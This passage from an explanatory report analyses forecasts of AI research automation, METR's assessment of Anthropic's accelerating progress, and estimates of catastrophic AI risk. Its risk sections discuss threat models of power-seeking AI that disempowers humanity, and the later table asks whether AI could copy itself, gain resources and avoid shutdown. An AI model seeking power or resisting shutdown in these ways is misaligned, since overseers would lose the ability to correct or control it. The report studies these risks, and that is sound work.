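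| Uplift today of 4, from the survey | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from the surveys | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4 and doubling time of 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |

The forecast depends little on what level of uplift counts as full automation, which is one reason the group prefers this anchor. It depends much more on today's uplift and how fast it is growing, and the evidence for both was poor. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because the trial had probably missed the people and tasks that gain most. He also considered a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI made AI research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive.

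The doubling time came mostly from two staff surveys at Anthropic. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The model behind the later figure, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had a sense that growth was slower.

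The two survey figures are not directly comparable, because 1.25 is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and 4 is the geometric mean from a different survey. A few very high answers can pull up a geometric mean.

Kokotajlo accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this does not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown. That is true if staff overstate the gain by a constant factor, but not if they overstate uplift itself by a constant factor. If both uplift figures are 1.2 times too high, the corrected values are 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain grew 56-fold rather than twelvefold. If staff overestimate uplift by a factor of about 1.5, as developers did in METR's first trial, the earlier figure falls below 1, and there is no gain whose doubling could be measured.

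The revenue anchor relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. They expected growth to slow, so their median estimate of the current growth rate was five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue takes 17 months to rise another tenfold if it grows fivefold a year, and 12 months if it grows tenfold a year.

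Revenue can also grow for reasons other than capability, such as a company using more of its computing power to serve customers. Todd found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total, so the speedup does not show that either company's models were improving faster.

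### What the agreement could show

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out in his head what dates they would give, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. He also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

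The methods were less independent than this suggests. Lifland and his coauthors acknowledge in a footnote that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his own uplift parameters. Even without seeing any results, a forecaster with a date in mind can choose parameters that favor it, because it is obvious that a shorter doubling time will give an earlier date.

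All three anchors also used the same model, which supplied the growth of computing power, the growth of the research workforce and the effect of AI on research. In the log R / log g formula, the anchors gave different estimates of R but took their forecasts of g from that model. If its g is too low, all three dates are too late by similar amounts and still agree.

The group had just fixed one error of this kind. Earlier versions treated today's rate of progress as what human researchers would achieve without AI. The August version dropped this approximation because AI was beginning to speed up research noticeably, and keeping it would have made the Automated Coder arrive too early in the model. Comparing anchors could not have revealed the error, since each would have depended on the same approximation.

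Close agreement is unsurprising when methods share inputs. If each forecast date has a standard deviation of 12 months, two methods with independent errors would agree within three months 14% of the time, while two methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 would do so 42% of the time.

The three authors used the same model, then adjusted its results to allow for what it left out. Their forecasts are further evidence that the person choosing the parameters mattered more than the anchor.

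| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart. Lifland allowed for undiscovered faults and a possible shortage of training data, while Kokotajlo made almost no adjustment, partly because his three anchors agreed. The model's probability by January 2030 was 70%, but Halstead lowered it to 60% because he thought the model was too confident.

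### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The August model predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, and METR was already collecting data that could test it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment beyond free use of the company's models.

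METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its recent growth is only a correction and 1.9 overstates the speed-up. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to ability and 1.4 could be too low for Anthropic.

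The choice of models also matters within Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He writes that with public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was equally fast before and after it. A jump and a lasting increase in speed can produce the same average over a year, but only a lasting increase justifies a faster forecast for the next year. The internal models make a single jump less plausible, but outsiders cannot test those models.

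METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, although factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9, because no benchmark measures what Anthropic would have achieved without AI.

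Anthropic said it redacted so much of METR's evidence because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether this evidence was less ambiguous than the index or only more extensive.

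Anthropic's estimate had been close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In a private version of the August report, the company put its central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

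A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that level for acceleration that AI plausibly causes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### The revised forecasts

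*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This is roughly the result if AI causes 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In August, Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

The revision also changed the milestone to the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would choose automated researchers without any people over a team of the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than automated coding, so the forecast changed more than the move from "November 2027" in August to "2027" in November suggests. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027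 unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

Several of the new methods depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Main evidence | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of research taste | Recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
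| Exponential growth in labour uplift | Staff's own estimates | Mid-2028 |
| Share of research tasks at each level of automation | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extra uplift for each point on the capabilities index | Recent acceleration, with or without staff estimates | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified feedback model | Assumes that software progress alone can keep accelerating | 2027 |
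| August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | METR's assessment | February 2027 |

The dates are close together again, for much the same reason as in August. Several of the methods use METR's finding of faster progress, and at least two use staff estimates. If the speed-up at Anthropic was a temporary jump, most of these dates are too early. Extending the staff estimates gives the latest date, although the authors suspect that those estimates are too optimistic.

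The February 2027 forecast deserves particular caution. The forecasters got it by running their existing model many times and discarding every run that did not match METR's estimate. This is a sound way to update if the model has the right structure and the surprising result came from unlucky guesses about its inputs. But they also looked for why the model had been wrong, including faults in its structure, and reached no firm conclusion. The runs they kept came from the far end of the model's range, and are a poor guide if that range was wrong.

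The forecast also depends on when the acceleration began. If the runs must match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November, the forecast date moves later. Between those months, the gain above normal speed rose from 0.2 to 0.7, which means it doubled every 3.3 months. But nobody measured the May speed-up with anything like the precision needed to tell 1.2 from 1.3, and if it was 1.3, the doubling time was 4.9 months.

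Davidson, who published a successor to Cotra's biological anchors model in 2023, drew a narrower conclusion from METR's results. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links:

1. More capable AI does more research labour.
2. More labour produces more total research effort, even if computing power for experiments does not grow faster.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

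Davidson found strong evidence for the link from capability to labour, since a moderate increase in capability seems to have produced much more labour. He changed his view of the link from labour to research effort only slightly. If computing power had tightly limited research, extra labour could not have doubled the pace, but such a limit could still appear later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case labour cannot replace them.

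Davidson also points out that the acceleration matters even if AI's role in it is doubtful. If the same research effort is producing more progress than before, effort must increase capability more than forecasters thought. He now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner, but says progress may or may not keep accelerating after that.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers several other people who changed their forecasts, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts agree better than before, but people who revise their dates after reading the same assessment do not add independent evidence for it. In his earlier article, Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's staff, had not expected a substantial speed-up. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

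### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

AI assistance affects only some of what makes models better, so researchers must become much more than twice as productive for overall progress to double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimated how much more productive they must become. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

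The calculation begins with effective compute, which grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. Let c be the contribution of training compute to yearly growth and s the contribution of algorithms, both in orders of magnitude. If total growth rises by a factor of a while c stays the same, algorithmic progress must speed up by

m = a + (a − 1)·c/s

When a is 2, m is 3 if training compute and algorithms contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributes half as much as algorithms. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

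Algorithmic progress in turn requires both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

With experiment compute unchanged, labour must then increase by the square of m, which gives 4 to 9.

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements faster, so the uplift needed to sustain the new pace keeps growing. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to "maybe" 10, and describes it as very uncertain. An uplift of 10 means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, which would help much more than adding nine colleagues for each researcher.

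Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models, and Cotra found the match surprisingly good. The next table shows how easily the calculation could have given a different result. It leaves out the final allowance for harder ideas and sets c equal to s throughout.

| Premises | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles overall progress | 3.0 | 9 |
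| The same, with labour's exponent at 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| AI causes 80% of a 1.9-fold pace | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| AI causes 80% of a 1.5-fold pace, the low end of METR's interval | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| AI causes 80% of a 2.8-fold pace, the high end | 3.9 | 15 |
| AI causes 80% of a 1.4-fold pace, the figure for all developers | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Progress doubles, and experiment compute grows as much as labour | 3.0 | 3.0 |

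METR's confidence interval alone gives a calculated uplift of about 3 to 15, because squaring magnifies the uncertainty in the original measurement. Staff could therefore have reported a wide range of uplifts and still seemed to confirm the calculation. If the 12 they reported is too high by a factor of 1.5, the factor found in METR's first developer trial, the corrected figure is 8, which is also within the range.

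The two estimates may not be fully independent either. Lorica writes that METR's team examined employee surveys. METR may therefore have relied on what staff believe when it judged how much of the acceleration AI had caused, though the rise in benchmark scores doesn't depend on those beliefs.

The most important disputed premise concerns experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because otherwise their ideas wait to be tested. Allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the simple version above, it reduces the labour uplift from 9 to 3.

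Davidson assumes that labour sped up but computing power did not. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can run many more experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. Anthropic's records of experiment compute since 2024 could show whether Davidson or Tadepalli is right. If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration depends on a supply of chips that AI researchers can't increase by working faster.

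Another estimate of uplift comes from how much code Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate the effect on research output. If coding and other work matter equally and nothing else has sped up, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5. Some colleagues at METR thought it relied too heavily on one measure.

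AI-written code may be longer than necessary, or do things nobody would have paid a person to code. If AI uses 1.8 times as much code for the same purpose, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2.1. Gains outside coding would raise the estimate.

Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 refer to periods about five months apart. If both are right and measure the same thing, the gain from AI (the estimate minus 1) must have grown sixfold in that time, doubling about every two months. That is about as fast as the rise in staff estimates between September 2025 and April 2026, before the group corrected it for Mythos. The lower estimate of 2.7, based on models from all developers, would imply almost no growth since the spring. The gap between 2.5 and 10 is more informative than the match between 10 and 12, because one of the two estimates behind the gap rests on a count of code rather than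 on people's impressions of their own speed.

Running Cotra's calculation backwards helps to explain why METR's result surprised the AI Futures Project. If training compute and algorithms contribute equally, a labour uplift of u speeds up overall progress by a factor of (1 + √u) / 2. Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2 gives a speed-up of 1.2, which is generous because the estimate covers only coding. A speed-up of 1.7 requires an uplift of almost 6. If the gain doubled every five months, the uplift would have reached almost 6 around July 2027, eight months after METR published its assessment. The staff survey's figure of 4, which Kokotajlo had halved, gives a speed-up of 1.5 as early as April.

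The disagreement among the August update's inputs was therefore already a warning, even though its dates agreed. Estimates of uplift from the survey, the developer trial and Greenblatt's private estimate ranged from 1.04 to 4, and the anchor that the forecasters trusted most used a compromise between them. No one could have shown in August that the survey was closest, but the forecasters could have shown that the date depended heavily on which source was right, and that the agreement of three anchors didn't establish which one was.

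### Speeding up researchers and replacing them

Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up human researchers would not show how soon AI could replace them.

A high uplift limits how much of the work can still depend on people. Suppose AI does a share p of the work instantly and gives no help with the rest. Researchers then work at most 1 / (1 − p) times as fast, so a tenfold uplift requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work. If inventing and judging ideas takes a fifth of the time and AI doesn't help with it, uplift cannot exceed fivefold.

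Testing more ideas can partly replace judgement, so that limit is not absolute. A researcher who can test twenty ideas in the time it used to take to test one needs less skill in choosing among them. Kwa's data suggest that some of this substitution happens. The amount of code rose eightfold, but faster coding could at most have doubled it if researchers had spent half their time coding and could not use more code without a matching increase in other work. Anthropic also wrote in April 2026 that AI was mainly speeding up the engineering in its research, with less effect on research judgement. A large uplift is therefore possible even if people still supply most of the ideas.

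A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to supply the ideas itself. Extrapolating from staff uplift or benchmark scores assumes that progress in engineering will carry over to invention at about the same rate. There is some evidence for this. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But a computer could check the answers to those tasks, and recognising the best of several experiments is easier than thinking of one that nobody has tried.

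## Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 75%, and they can't yet be checked against outcomes. Different definitions explain some of the spread, but most of it remains when forecasters consider the same event.

### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines an existential catastrophe as any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This includes extinction and, in Carlsmith's view, almost certainly permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive but AI systems control their future. Forecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament also considered a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

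Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. By May 2022 he had raised this to more than 10%. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was also 5%, but the mean was about 14% because some respondents gave much higher answers. The tournament medians in the table come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

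| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
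| AI experts, tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 2.13% |

The choice of event affects the estimates, since both tournament groups thought the lesser disaster was at least four times as likely as extinction. But the groups disagreed widely about both events. The experts' median was eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and almost six times theirs for the lesser disaster.

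The experts' 3% is close to the 5% from both Carlsmith and the survey, but these estimates are not fully independent. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

Wording can also have a huge effect on estimates. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and about 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples.

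### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith reached his estimate of 5% by splitting the question into six conditions that would all have to be true by 2070 for a catastrophe to occur. He estimated the probability of each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The AI systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make plans to achieve goals and understand how gaining power over people would help.

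Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, later had a group of them review Carlsmith's argument. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their medians from May 2023. This is the best available comparison because Carlsmith and the superforecasters estimated the probability of the same event happening by the same date.

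| Step, assuming all earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, product so far | Superforecasters, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build and afford such systems | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
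| 4. Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three steps, and the products of the two sets of probabilities are almost the same after four steps. The largest disagreement is about step 5, whether society could stop a disaster from getting worse, which accounts for 65% of the gap between the final products on a logarithmic scale. Steps 4 and 6 add another 57%, and the first three steps offset 22%.

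Earlier dates for powerful AI would therefore do little to settle this dispute. The tournament's AI experts predicted benchmark results better than its superforecasters did, but that is mainly evidence about step 1, where the Good Judgment group already gave a higher estimate than Carlsmith. It is much weaker evidence about whether governments would contain a dangerous system.

Carlsmith accepted that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from the loss of all human control. He still gave step 5 a 40% chance because he thought a world that had allowed that much damage would already be in serious trouble. He regards step 6 as largely a question of ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the superforecasters' estimate for that step with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates to 0.5%.

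The superforecasters gave 1% when Good Judgment asked them directly for the overall probability. This is a fifth of Carlsmith's original estimate and less than a tenth of his revised one. He moved only slightly towards their estimate, because their written reviews had not persuaded him and superforecasters are less proven on long-term questions. He had also expected many thoughtful people to disagree with him. But he acknowledged that their lower numbers should make him less confident, since higher ones would have made him more confident.

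### The dispute over multiplying steps

Yudkowsky and others argue that multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces estimates that are too low, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. One cause is that people do not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By step 5, a forecaster should be picturing a world where companies have deployed dangerous systems and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Someone still picturing today's world will probably set the probability too low.

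People may also avoid probabilities close to 100%. If six steps each have a 90% chance, the product is 53%, but a forecaster who gives each one 80% gets 26%. With twelve steps, the same change reduces the product from 28% to 7%.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected that Carlsmith had framed the problem backwards, because survival requires many things to go right. Soares gave 85% to the first step, 95% to a version of the alignment step (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), and 95% to catastrophe given those two, which multiply to about 77%. Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He would have asked how the world could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it could avoid one particular chain of events.

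The framing matters most for forecasters who give middling probabilities. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's six probabilities is 61%. A forecaster who gives 61% to each of six steps towards catastrophe estimates the risk at 5%. If the same forecaster gives 61% to each of six requirements for survival, the chance of survival is 5% and the risk is 95%. Each list pushes the estimate in one direction, so a forecaster who uses either one needs a reason to think that every item on it is necessary.

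A decomposition can also leave out routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's examples include someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity despite weak incentives, and a less capable system seeking power. He therefore treats 5% as a lower bound and would add one or two percentage points. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that he nevertheless treated the chance of all six steps as roughly equal to the whole risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith replies in the report that the steps capture his main uncertainties and he would worry much less if one of them proved false.

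He also argues that people who estimate an event's probability directly can overlook how many things the event requires, so the fact that multiplying probabilities may introduce bias does not show that direct estimates are better. As a check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, because he had deliberately kept the versions consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

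The superforecasters' answers provide a better test. Their direct estimate of 1% is five times the product of their six medians, as the critics would predict. But multiplying medians can create a gap even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps as 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. Multiplying each person's own probabilities gives 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. The fivefold gap is therefore compatible with a bias against high probabilities, but does not measure the size of that bias.

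### Distributions instead of single numbers

Carlsmith was unsure of all six numbers. Their product ranged from about 1% with low-end values for every step to about 40% with high-end values. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments were on his mind.

In 2022 the forum writer Froolow replaced the single numbers in Carlsmith's model with distributions. Froolow argued that most of the risk comes from a minority of possible worlds where every step is likely, so the risk in a typical world is much lower than the average. The next table shows the effect in a simple example with six steps. In the second and third rows, each step has an equal chance of being 20% or 80% likely, so its average probability is still 50%.

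| Assumption | Average risk | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is 50% likely | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Each step is 20% or 80% likely, independently of the others | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| All steps are 20% likely, or all are 80% likely | 13% | Either 0.006% or 26%, with equal chances |

With independent steps, uncertainty leaves the average unchanged but reduces the median to a quarter of the average. About two thirds of the total risk comes from the 11% of cases in which at least five steps are 80% likely. This supports Froolow's point about concentration, but it does not make a catastrophe less probable. The average gives the probability of a catastrophe, while the median describes how dangerous a typical possible world is.

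The spread of estimates is still useful for decisions. If research could show whether the risk is high or low, governments could reserve their most expensive precautions for the case where it is high.

Correlation between the steps can make the average much higher, as the last row shows. If AI goals are very hard to control, for example, steps 3, 4 and 5 all become more likely. Carlsmith also tried sampling from ranges, which gave a narrower spread than setting every step high or low, but he noted that the sampling missed some correlations. Replacing his point estimates with independent distributions therefore avoids false precision about each step, but it still assumes that the steps are independent, which may matter more.

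*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether a single probability is suitable for describing AI risk. Its example is a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET calls the lower figure "belief" and the upper one "plausibility", and argues that this kind of ignorance dominates AI risk. Reporting both figures would show whether two forecasters disagree about the evidence or only about how to fill the gaps in it. They would still have to fill those gaps when deciding how much to spend on safety.

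### A collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers recruited the eleven concerned participants mainly through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. They chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not measure how divided opinion is more widely.

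Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and had paired calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read arguments for AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was much narrower than Carlsmith's, covering only extinction or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI after GPT-4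 rather than to the arguments they had heard.

Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other. In a final survey, each group could list most of the other's main arguments. Both groups also reasoned that an outcome is less likely if it depends on many steps, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, while one concerned participant wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival would require many things to go right.

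The groups still disagreed about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The ratio between the medians is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the difference in percentage points is larger. The sceptics' belief that some people would survive in remote places explains only part of the disagreement.

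Participants in projects like this often fail to persuade each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on researchers who had worked with their scientific opponents. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Similar fears on different timescales

The two groups were much closer when they looked further ahead. The median probability they gave to AI surpassing people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the concerned group a 40% chance. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being.

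The groups differed mainly on timing. Participants estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median estimate was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics thought that AI would need physical as well as cognitive abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

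Good Judgment's superforecasters also saw more risk over a longer period. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the two gives a 2.4% chance of catastrophe, not counting any risk from AGI that arrives after 2070. This is more than twice the 1% they gave Carlsmith's scenario by 2070. When a question has a deadline, forecasters who disagree about how fast AI will develop can therefore seem to disagree about whether it is dangerous.

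The groups also started from different comparisons. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. Concerned participants pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

### Questions that resolve by 2030

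The organisers hoped to find near-term events that would bring the groups closer. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated the risk if it did not happen from

P(U) = P(C) · P(U given C) + P(not C) · P(U given not C)

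where U is the existential catastrophe and C is the near-term event. The table gives group medians, which come from different people and so need not satisfy the formula exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Concerned group's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
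| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 24% |
| Major powers are at war for a year or more | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 19% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% / 25% |

A good question for this purpose concerns an event that people disagree about the likelihood of, but whose implications for the risk they agree on. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think catastrophe is 90% likely if some event happens and very unlikely if it doesn't. They will almost agree once they know whether the event has happened. The project found no question like this.

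Of the questions considered, the METR question was expected to bring the groups closest together, but learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. A positive result would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1%. Questions about capability milestones were expected to narrow the gap even less. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but neither group had expected success in mathematics to change its estimate much.

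For both groups, the most informative near-term question was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The sceptics cared most about other superforecasters, and the concerned group about prominent alignment researchers. This may be reasonable, since experts who changed their minds would probably have seen new evidence. But if each group waits for its own peers to change their minds, the two groups could keep disagreeing for a long time.

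A list of events may also not fit how each person thinks about the problem. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's decomposition and filling in one's own probabilities. Good Judgment's superforecasters did this with Carlsmith's steps, and their answers located the disagreement more precisely than any of the 2030 questions did.

### Conditional trees

The Institute also interviewed experts to find better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named plausible events that would substantially change the estimate, and further events that would matter if the first ones happened. The result is a tree of possible futures with probabilities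 on its branches.

The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters judged how much each answer would change their view of the risk. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because people usually write platform questions about topics that interest them, not to gauge extinction risk.

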